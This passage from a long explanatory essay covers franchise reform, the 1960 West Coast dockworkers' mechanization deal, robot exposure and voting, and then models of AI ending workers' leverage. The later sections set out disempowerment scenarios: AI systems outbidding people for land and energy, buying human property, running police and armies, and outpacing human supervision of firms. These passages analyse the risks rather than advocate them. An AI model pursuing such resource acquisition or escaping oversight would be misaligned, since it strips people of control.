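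The sociologists Walter Korpi and Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed a different explanation, the power-resources view, in which workers' share depends on how well unions and labour parties organise them. Owners can use their money and control over investment every day, while workers' numbers have little effect until someone overcomes the problem Olson described and gets them to act together. Without such organisations, a poor majority may split by religion or region, or not vote, in which case the median voter's interest in redistribution has little effect.

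Swedish history fits this view, but it fits the others too. In November 1918 the Social Democrats led protests for democracy that Conservatives saw as a revolutionary threat, and full parliamentary government followed. Acemoglu and Robinson cite data showing no redistribution in Sweden before 1920 and a sharp increase afterwards. We cannot tell from Sweden whether the threat, the wider vote or a strong labour party mattered most, because all three arrived at about the same time, whereas in Britain they arrived further apart.

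### Testing the explanations on the Reform Acts

Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, told the House of Lords that he was reforming "to preserve, and not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson take such remarks as evidence that he feared a revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey. A speech would be weak evidence in any case, because Grey had to persuade lords who disliked reform, and he might have said whatever would move them.

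Votes are better evidence. The general election of spring 1831 was effectively a referendum on Grey's bill, which his Whig party and a few Radicals supported and the Tories opposed. The Swing riots had peaked after the previous election, which was held in the summer of 1830. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies.

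Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results and local conditions. In the quarter of constituencies with the most riots, at least twelve each, the reformers' share was 5.2 points higher than in the quarter with one or none. Across England, the reformers' share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with lifting it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the rise, although it is nearer two-fifths by these figures. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole rise.

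The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of the riots took place. This suggests that the riots did not simply happen in places that were already turning against the Tories. Aidt and Franck also used an instrument, as the study of threshing machines did with clay soil. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so the researchers used each constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots it would have. This would mislead if some other influence, such as news from London, had spread outwards in the same way, so they controlled for links with the capital.

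The rioters could not vote before or after the 1832 Act. It raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, mostly by adding better-off householders and tenants. The historian Fielding argues in *The ‘Great’ Reform Act of 1832* that the reformers gave the middle class the vote to avoid giving it to workers. This fits a fear of revolution, but not a promise to share income with the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that, in their model, a reform cannot serve as a commitment to share income if the poor remain a minority of voters. The Act looks more like an attempt to separate the middle class from the labourers.

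Members of Parliament also seem to have responded to different pressures than voters did. The bill passed a crucial stage in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members in that vote more than violence did. Riots in towns had some effect, but riots in the countryside had none. Self-interest mattered too, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why rural violence worried them less than it worried local voters.

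The Reform Act of 1867 gave many working men the vote. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and workers became the majority in every urban constituency. An economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park came shortly before the Act, as the threat theory would predict. But the Conservative minister Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one a year later. Some historians think he was competing for the new voters. *Victorian Voting* (Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen, 2019) uses poll books, which recorded how each person voted, to show that people already voted by party when the Act passed. This gave both parties a reason to seek the loyalty of new voters.

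Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli expected to gain. The Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where his party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. In their reading, Disraeli thought reform was coming anyway and wanted to limit the damage. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, considers it unclear why the Act passed.

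Redistribution followed slowly. In 1870, 40 per cent of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school, and by 1900 all of them were. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance came only between 1906 and 1914. That was about forty years after working men became the majority of urban voters, and two decades after a further Act doubled the electorate. The power-resources view explains this delay better than the median voter's income does, because the unions had their own party in the House of Commons by 1906. If the median voter's income were all that mattered, Parliament should have acted sooner.

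Estimates of inequality support the same conclusion. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it, inequality in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and fell to 0.44 in 1901. Historians dispute these figures, but if the figures are roughly right, most of the fall came before the main welfare reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the fall partly to the growing number of skilled workers.

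### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Unions also bargained directly with employers, sometimes over machinery. Until the 1950s, dockworkers on the US West Coast moved most cargo by hand. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that limited how much a crane could lift in one load and set a minimum number of men to work a ship. Other rules required dockworkers to unload and reload goods that truck drivers had already stacked. These rules created work and kept employers from saving much by buying machines.

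The union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that the union could not hold off machines forever and should sell its consent while employers still needed it. On 18 October 1960 the union and the employers signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which revised the rules on load limits, repeated handling and gang sizes. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, the employers were to be "freed of restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices".

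The union kept some of its work rules. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* reproduces clauses that still set a minimum gang for general cargo, including a winch driver and a hatch tender, who directed the loads in and out of the hold. The clauses also reserved the stacking of high piles for dockworkers. A truck driver could now load goods piece by piece, but only after dockworkers had broken down the pile.

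In return, the employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund, or $29 million over the life of the agreement. The money paid for early retirement and for guaranteed minimum weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. Labor Arts reports that the existing workforce also received guaranteed employment and dramatic increases in wages and benefits, which gave workers a share of the industry's higher profits. Unlike the weavers, whose claim to compensation was only theoretical, the dockworkers were paid.

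The compensation went to fully registered union members. Casual workers had no claim on the fund, and neither did partly registered men, whom employers hired when there were too few full members. People who would have found dock jobs in later years were not represented in the negotiations. Carlsson and Stallone (1996) interviewed Herb Mills, a former official of the union's San Francisco branch, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. In their introduction, they call the deal a submission to faster work and say it divided the workforce into new layers.

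The dockworkers did so much better than the weavers because they could shut down their industry by closing every port on the coast, and the weavers had no such power. The dockworkers were also lucky that trade with Asia grew very quickly in the 1960s. There was more cargo to handle even as each ton needed fewer people, which made it easier for employers to keep their promises. Air Freight News (2023) credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports benefit from this growth while union resistance held back ports on the East and Gulf coasts.

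But a union can trade away a particular work rule only once. In 1971 the dockworkers began their first coastwide strike since 1948, partly over who should load containers, and in 2023 their resistance to automation was delaying a new contract. They could still bargain because ports needed them, but many people replaced by robots and computers after 1980 lacked that leverage.

### How workers exposed to robots voted

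Union membership fell in most rich countries from the 1980s, while machines took over more routine work, such as assembling parts or processing forms. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) reviewed research on the political effects of workplace technology. They found that routine workers had lost most from recent technology and were more likely than others to support populist parties. But technology had also produced a large group of winners, who tended to support the existing political order.

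This effect is hard to measure because automation creates winners and losers in the same town, so comparing regions misses part of it. Comparing people by their current jobs is also flawed, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a van and would count as a driver. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore used each person's background and the jobs that had existed in the region to estimate which jobs that person would probably have had before robots spread.

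Suppose a man of a certain age and education would have had an equal chance of doing factory work, which scores 0.8 for how easily machines can do it, or care work, which scores 0.2. His vulnerability is the average of the two scores, 0.5, whatever job he has now. The researchers combined such scores with the pace at which each country was adopting robots, so the same man would be more exposed in a country that was adopting them quickly.

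They applied the method to voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to foreigners, anxiety about status, traditional cultural views and exposure to globalisation. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, in case a country's own economic troubles had affected both its politics and its use of robots. It also found that more exposed people felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and had less confidence that they could influence politics.

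The exposure score is a prediction and does not record whether a person lost a job to a robot. The study therefore shows that people threatened by robots moved to the right, but cannot separate those who lost work from those who feared losing it. The Institute for the Future of Work summarises research suggesting that the two groups behave differently. Radical-right parties attract people who are getting by but fear a decline, while those already in hardship are more likely to lose interest in politics.

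In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared local labour markets in the 2016 US presidential election. They found that support for Donald Trump was significantly higher where robots had spread more, even after allowing for offshoring and import competition. They estimated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won the presidency.

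Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have changed the outcome. The calculation also assumes that robots caused the change in votes and that nothing else would have been different without them. The data describe places, so they cannot show that the people who lost work were the ones who switched to Trump. Their neighbours might have switched instead, perhaps because a shrinking factory hurt the whole town. The European study measures individual exposure, which makes it more plausible that exposed workers changed their votes.

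### Why exposed workers did not turn against machine owners

Trump and Europe's radical right attacked imports and immigration more than the owners of robots. One explanation for their success is that displaced workers did not know why they had lost their jobs. *Misattributed blame* argues that people threatened by automation often blame globalisation and then demand policies that do little for them. Gallego and Kurer also consider this possible. Shoppers can easily see foreign goods, but few people outside a factory know how many workers its latest machine replaced.

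The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experimental studies to test whether information about automation would change people's minds. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views against trade and immigration even after they saw evidence that automation was by far the larger threat to jobs. They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). The results suggest that ignorance was not the main obstacle to changing their views, although reading a few facts in a survey is a weak treatment compared with years of political campaigning.

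Politicians may have had good reasons to target trade rather than automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists in rich countries are united against imports but divided over automation, because domestic robots eliminate manufacturing jobs while making the country less dependent on foreigners. A politician who wants their support will therefore promise tariffs. Voters who expect a tariff to save their jobs then have less reason to demand compensation such as unemployment insurance.

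The winners among wage earners also made a class movement less likely. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers over time and compared industries that invested more in digital technology with those that invested less. They found that workers with at least a middling education generally gained from the investment, and that those who gained became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives. Marx would have put these workers in the same class as the people whose jobs disappeared, but they voted like members of a different class, which they were by Weber's definition.

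Some voters were right to blame trade, such as those in towns whose only factory closed because of cheap imports. Colantone, one of the researchers behind the European study, told Bocconi University that import competition had led to the decline of entire industrial districts. Firms that adopted robots, by contrast, tended to succeed and produced wealth that governments could in principle redistribute. Other voters may have opposed immigration for reasons that had nothing to do with work.

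Other evidence suggests that some workers did see machines as the problem. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which most people viewed new technology at work positively. Those who worried about it wanted governments to slow it down but showed little extra interest in compensation. Their position is closer to the machine-breakers' than to the dockworkers', and it is hard to describe as mistakenly blaming foreigners.

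*Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) describes an experiment with a result closer to class politics. Workers who feared automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. This conflicts with Zhang's finding, possibly because people respond differently to a threat to their own job than to news about jobs in general, which they may expect to affect somebody else.

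Workers who want to join a union also can't always find one. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected the decline of unions partly explained why economic distress had helped the right. A union can tell its members who profits from a machine and help them demand a share, while workers without a union hear about the economy mainly from politicians and the media. He and his colleagues had not yet tested this idea, but were collecting two decades of data on union membership by industry and region to do so.

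## Whether AI would end workers' bargaining power, 2017–2026

Employers paid the West Coast dockworkers to accept machines because no port could run without dockworkers. Past machines replaced people in some kinds of work but not others, so some workers could always withhold labour that employers needed. Since 2017, economists and essayists have asked what would happen if AI could do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people can. AI of this kind does not exist yet, so their answers are models and arguments rather than empirical findings.

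### When more machines raise wages

Capital often makes workers more valuable. A driver with a lorry moves more goods than a porter with a handcart and can earn more. Whether wages keep up as capital grows depends on how easily employers can use capital in place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers use σ per cent more capital per worker.

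A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, links output (Y) to capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The 0.4 is the weight on capital. If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, labour's share of income is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4k^r), where k is capital per worker. When k is 1, labour's share is 60 per cent at any elasticity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says American workers have received about that share of national output for over a century. The table shows what happens if capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

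| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | 94% | +144% |
| 1 | +151% | 60% | +151% |
| 2 | +248% | 32% | +86% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | +360% | 13% | No change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra capital is of little use without extra labour. Ten lorries per driver, for example, are little more useful than one, so drivers are scarce and receive nearly all the income. At an elasticity of 2, r is one half, k^r is the square root of 10, or 3.16, and labour's share falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.86, or 32 per cent. Wages still rise by 86 per cent because each worker has more equipment, but the gap between workers and owners widens.

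Wages do not fall in any row, because the formula treats all capital as equipment for a fixed number of workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, studied machines that add to the supply of labour instead. In their model, Y = F(K, H + M), where H is human labour, M is machine labour, and K is other capital, such as buildings and tools. One unit of machine labour does the same work as one unit of human labour.

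Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output and receive half of it, while the owners of buildings and tools receive the rest. Then 300 robots arrive, each as productive as a worker. If output is the square root of K × (H + M), where K is the stock of buildings and tools, H is the number of workers and M is the number of robots, and K starts at 100, the income divides as follows.

| | Before the robots | After 300 robots arrive | After buildings and tools quadruple |
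|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Workers' pay | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Robot owners' income | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Income from buildings and tools | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Output doubles when the robots arrive, but pay halves, because labour is now four times as plentiful and buildings and tools are scarce. High returns then encourage owners to add buildings and tools, and pay recovers. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that in this simplest case workers end up no worse off in absolute terms, although their share of income falls from a half to an eighth and approaches zero as robots multiply. They cite research suggesting that other capital could take decades to catch up, so the recovery may be slow.

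If robots are plentiful and the supply of land is fixed, landowners eventually collect the gains and real wages fall. Even workers whose pay holds steady may lose, because rich people can outbid them for homes near city centres, leaving them with longer commutes.

Robots also put a ceiling on pay. An employer who can rent a robot for £15,000 a year will not pay a person £30,000 for the same work. If the rent falls to £3,000, the person can earn no more than that, which is too little to live on in Britain. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people paid such a market wage could not feed themselves well enough to work, so employers could not hire them unless the government supported them.

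We cannot tell from past data which row of the first table will apply, because labour-replacing AI would itself change the elasticity. As labour's share shrinks, inventors gain less by replacing workers and may turn to saving land or energy instead. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could limit the fall in labour's share, but they note that the last step to full replacement may remain profitable enough for someone to take it.

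They are optimistic about compensation in principle. A tax on rising land values does not reduce the amount of land, so a government could use one to compensate workers without making the economy less productive. They leave aside whether any government would do so, which depends partly on what workers can threaten to withhold.

### What a strike is worth

Suppose that a shutdown costs a factory's owners 40 and that half of all strikes shut it down. A strike then costs the owners 20 on average, so they will concede up to 20 to avoid one. If machines take over most of the work, so that a shutdown costs only 4, the owners will concede up to 2.

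The threat of a strike may even disappear. Workers who would lose 5 in pay by striking might strike to win 20 but not to win 2, and owners who know the workers won't strike can offer them nothing.

Growth could offset some of the loss. If the economy became a hundred times larger and workers were needed a tenth as much, a shutdown would cost 400, and the workers could win up to 200. That is ten times the earlier concession, even though they would have less influence over the economy. This works only if the owners still need workers for something, so workers could win concessions this way if AI could do nearly everything, but not if it could do everything.

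Workers who do only a tenth of the work can also still be essential to all of it. If electricians did a tenth of the work in a data centre but nothing ran without them, their strike would still cost the owners the full 40, and fewer workers would share any concession. This is the low-elasticity case again, in which most of the income goes to the scarce input. But the money would go to electricians, not to the programmers and clerks whom AI had replaced, and the owners would then have a strong incentive to build robots that could replace the electricians.

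Some work may stay human because customers or citizens want a person to do it. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* considers sport, care, and posts such as judge, politician and military officer, and finds difficulties with each. Sport rewards only an elite, the popularity of AI counselling suggests that many people care more about the result than about who provides it, and a society could hardly support itself by making and interpreting its own laws.

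The Strategist also reports a more general argument from comparative advantage, which holds that people could find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a computer can write 20 letters an hour or do research worth £1,000 an hour. Each letter takes it three minutes and costs £50 in lost research, so a firm would pay a person £40 to spend an hour writing one. But the argument assumes that computers are scarce. If the firm can rent another for £10 an hour, a letter costs 50p, and nobody will pay a person more than that to write it. Comparative advantage would still give that person a job, but it would pay too little to live on or to be worth striking over.

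### Why states might need their citizens less

Governments have had reasons other than strikes to look after ordinary people. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted to be rich and powerful has needed educated and fairly free citizens to run its economy, pay its taxes and serve in its army. They compare a state with labour-replacing AI to one with oil. Governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. AI could have a stronger effect because, unlike oil, it could also replace soldiers and officials.

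Norway's experience suggests that countries with strong institutions could escape the curse. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and its voters shared in the proceeds. But Norway is an incomplete test, because its government still needs Norwegians to work.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that European elites gave up wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes. Elites also had an interest in public schools and health care because they needed skilled, healthy workers. AI and robots would weaken both motives, and Carvalho sees no reason why elites would then support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

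Carvalho argues that even under feudalism, lords and workers depended on each other more than robot owners and workers would. Lords specialised in violence and could not grow their own food, so they needed peasants, stewards, butchers and blacksmiths, and had traditional obligations to them. An owner of robots would need none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm its land and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars, pays wages or buys much, so the government has few transactions to tax.

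The power to strike could pass to AI companies. If a few of them supplied much of the world's mental labour, they could withdraw it from a country that displeased them, which Carvalho likens to a national strike. This would be harder if models were cheap, which he thought had become more likely with the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But even if hundreds of firms sold AI at low prices, employers would have little use for workers.

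Carvalho presents this as a worst case and supports it mainly with reasoning. His best data come from research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This suggests that AI can weaken the threat of revolt long before it replaces workers, at least where the government does not face elections.

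Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that elites turn against anyone. They distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments working in their interest. People exert explicit influence when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also have implicit influence because firms and governments cannot function without their work, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The importance of this implicit influence is easy to miss because it has never been absent.

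Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces workers, with each loss making the next one easier. Companies that save on wages have more money for lobbying. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages have less reason to listen to voters. Firms and students stop investing in the skills for a job they expect AI to take, which makes people less able to compete for that job. No one has to intend harm, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not.

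In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford. They do not think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

These arguments may underestimate the power of voting. Pensioners have little work to withhold, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, and politicians who propose cuts usually lose support. If most people lost their wages, the median voter would have much more to gain from redistribution than today. But voters in countries without AI companies would not have this remedy.

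It is harder to say whether leaders would still have to accept election results. A president who wants to ignore a defeat today needs soldiers, police and officials to go along, and some may refuse. Machines that obey whoever commands them would remove this obstacle. The pensioners' example doesn't settle the question, because governments that pay pensions still rely on working people to enforce their laws. The economist Paul Krugman thinks the very rich already have so much political influence in the United States that AI will do more damage there than it would in a more equal country, unless the damage provokes a backlash.

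### Whether owners would still need customers

Owners who need no workers may still need people to buy their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all skilled workers, so that everyone earns an unskilled wage. The middle class disappears, along with the market for many mass-produced goods. Saint-Paul assumes that the owners, whom he calls oligarchs, control policy, so any redistribution must serve the interests of at least some of them.

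People in the model buy one of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Suppose every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make, and each worker earns 10. Each worker buys the first ten goods, and the owners who make those goods each earn a profit of 0.5 per worker. The owner who makes the twelfth good sells nothing.

A one-third tax on profits would pay for a basic income of 2, which would let workers buy twelve goods. The owner of the twelfth good would then make 0.33 after tax instead of nothing. The owner of the first good, perhaps bread, already had customers and would see profit fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

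The outcome depends on which owners have power. If the maker of the twelfth good decides policy alone, workers get the basic income. If the government cannot collect enough tax to pay for it, that owner would rather block AI and keep the old middle class. But if all owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities win, because owners as a group earn 5 per worker without the tax and 4 with it. Saint-Paul finds that there is then no redistribution.

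Owners' need for customers would therefore divide them, but it would not give workers much leverage, because owners who pay tax so that people can buy their goods are partly paying for the goods themselves. Saint-Paul's model is also favourable to workers in that they still earn an unskilled wage. Fully labour-replacing AI could eliminate that too, and in Carvalho's example of the car factory, the owners stop selling to the public altogether.

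### The permanent underclass

In 2025 and 2026, versions of these arguments spread through Silicon Valley as a warning that people had only a few years to get rich before AI made everyone's position permanent, and that those without capital by then would belong to a "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* to an earlier essay in which Laine had made many of these arguments.

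Laine feared stagnation more than poverty. AI would be better than any human scientist or company founder, so nobody could rise by talent. Everyone would have equally good AI advisers, so their savings would grow at about the same rate and the distribution of wealth would hardly change. Laine's best case, in a passage that Alexander quotes, would resemble "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

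Alexander gave eight reasons for doubt, some of them deliberately outlandish, and thought it fairly likely that governments would step in. Voters may tolerate billionaires while capitalism drives growth, but they may be less tolerant of billionaires who live forever and do not work. If taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, large fortunes would gradually shrink relative to the economy. He doubted that it would matter much if rich families divided their fortunes among many children, because some families would not do so.

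Another of his reasons complicates the idea of two classes. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would still have $50,000. People born centuries later would have missed the early growth. The widest gap might then be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor, though it would be just as permanent for those born late.

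In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander was more dismissive. He observed that the people spreading the phrase were well-off and afraid of being merely comfortable while others became oligarchs. He saw only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between "total annihilation" and "infinite post-scarcity" in which oligarchs took everything. Even then, he joked, people would be fine. Because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, they would at worst own a moon in one of his galaxies.

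In a much richer world, generosity would cost relatively little. Giving every person on Earth $10,000 a year would cost about $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world now produces annually. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would cost less than 1 per cent of annual output. One generous government or a few generous owners could then end poverty without anyone forcing them to.

However, this faces the commitment problem, because recipients without leverage could not make a donor keep paying. Alexander's answer to the fear of poverty is fairly strong, but it hardly addresses Laine's main complaint, because a person who lives on even a very large gift has no more say over the future than the giver allows.

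### Whether capital would protect its owners

Both sides of that argument assume that today's owners would keep what they own. The blogger Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks they would not. He pictures a pyramid with AI and robots at the base, doing all the work, and the state at the top, enforcing the law. Between them is a thin layer of owners who do not work, fight or govern, and whose wealth consists of claims that the state could cancel.

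In peacetime the state might leave the owners alone. Borretti expects that in a war for survival it would seize the factories of any owner who objected, and that neither the owners, who have no army, nor the workers they had replaced would stop it. The usual objection is that countries that respect property become richer than countries that confiscate it. He replies that this is because people stop working and investing when they expect the state to rob them, whereas an obedient AI would carry on under its new owner.

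Borretti says his disagreement with most readers comes down to whether the rich control the state, and he thinks the rich have less political power than people suppose. The evidence is mixed. Russia's oligarchs kept their money after 2000 only if they stayed out of Vladimir Putin's way. But in Britain before 1832, landowners largely were the state. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to merge with the security services, which would make it hard to tell who was expropriating whom.

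Rome is an older example of a ruling class that defeated the people below it and then lost its own position. Senators and other large landowners used slaves to outcompete small farmers, many of whom lost their land or fell into debt. By the fourth century, emperors were tying tenant farmers to the estates they worked. But the landowners had come to depend on professional soldiers, many from outside the empire, to protect their position. By the eighth century, new military rulers had replaced them across most of the former western empire. On this reading, the senators' mistake was to hand the use of force to others, and owners would repeat it if AI ran the police and the army.

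The comparison has limits, because Rome declined over centuries and many senatorial families kept their estates for generations or became bishops. A rich person who wants only a comfortable life might accept those odds. Still, the example undermines the advice to get rich quickly for safety, since wealth may protect its owner from unemployment but not from whoever controls the weapons.

According to Borretti, the officials and generals would be next. People sleep, think slowly and know less than the machines that advise them, so a state that left decisions to AI would have an advantage in war over one that waited for its president to decide. Leaders would end up approving choices they did not understand. He admits that an economy in which people and AI work together might be more effective, but says he has yet to see a convincing case for it. He also assumes that states will compete hard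 enough to punish any that keep people in charge, which an agreement between the main powers could prevent.

Others doubt that humanity as a whole could live off its investments. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes that people could stay in charge as a class of landlords who contributed almost nothing but owned the machines that did the work. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons to a lack of imagination. Kulveit and colleagues argue more specifically that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely, and shareholders who could not tell what their company was doing would own it mainly in name.

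In their most speculative scenario, Korinek and Stiglitz describe how people could lose their property by voluntarily selling it to AI systems that act for themselves. These systems are more patient than people and can earn more from land and energy, so they offer prices that few owners refuse. One generation sells, and its descendants cannot afford to buy the property back. To prevent this, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell certain resources to AI, which would create a kind of human reservation. The rule would work only if the AI systems obeyed it.

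If Borretti is right, the division between capital owners and workers would be temporary, and both would eventually depend on machines or on whoever controlled them. Owners would then have a selfish reason to support limits on AI. But each owner might still prefer to be the last to lose, just as Saint-Paul's makers of bread and luxuries disagree about a tax that would keep more of them in business.

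In the introduction to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine deny that any of this is inevitable and call for technology that keeps people economically relevant. People who expect to lose their leverage also have a reason to use it early, as the dockworkers did in 1960, but unlike the dockworkers, they could not strike later if the other side stopped paying. As a modest first step, Alexander suggests that the US government could ask AI companies to instruct their models to side with the government over the company when the two conflict. That would help voters only if they still controlled the government.

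## Who is meant by "we" in debates on advanced AI, 2018–2026

Capital owners and workers compete over the gains from AI, but they are on the same side if Borretti is right that both will end up depending on machines. Writers on advanced AI often choose between these views by how they use the word "we". When they write that we are building superintelligence, will benefit from it or may not survive it, they may mean everyone alive, everyone who will ever live, the citizens of one country, or people who own no capital. A policy that is good for one of these groups can be bad for another.

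### Humanity as the beneficiary

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages another person's affairs, such as a pension trustee.

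Unlike the members a pension trustee serves, humanity has no defined claims and cannot sue, and its members disagree about how to share the gains. In the society of 100 people, the new machine raised total income by 190 but made sixty people poorer. Someone who says that the machine benefited the society is right if they mean that total income rose, but wrong if they mean that every member gained. This ambiguity matters for OpenAI because its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Most people earn their living from such work, so the technology that is supposed to benefit all of humanity could begin by making most wage earners worse off.

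In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) made the claim more definite by proposing that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should receive some share of the benefit, as compensation for the risk its developers exposed them to. This gives people a claim that does not depend on a developer's generosity, but it leaves open how large the share should be and who could enforce it.

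### The climate precedent

Historians had already argued about a similar "we" in the debate on climate change. In *The Climate of History* (2009), Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote that humans had become a geological force, and that the history of capitalism alone could not explain a crisis that threatened the whole species. He thought climate change differed from an economic crisis because there were "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged".

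Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that humanity as a whole had not caused climate change, because a small number of British manufacturers chose steam power without consulting anyone else. Rich countries held less than a fifth of the world's population in 2008 but had produced nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. Malm and Hornborg also expected the rich to be able to protect themselves from the effects, and pointed to the different fates of black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

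Chakrabarty answered that a fairer world burning the same cheap fuel would have had a worse climate, because more people could have afforded to burn it. Inequality therefore helps show who should pay for the damage, but greater equality would not have prevented it.

The exchange mixes the question of who causes a danger with the question of who suffers from it. Nearly everyone burns some fossil fuel, whereas a few companies and their investors build the most advanced AI, so "we are building superintelligence" is even less accurate than "we are warming the planet". The claim that everyone would suffer could be stronger for AI than for climate change if AI led to extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, separates the two questions. In MIRI's *The Problem*, research labs build the technology and all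 of humanity is the likely victim. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how the letter angered other researchers who worked on the risks of AI. These critics said that it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harm that the industry was already causing, such as biased software that affects people's chances of getting a job or a loan.

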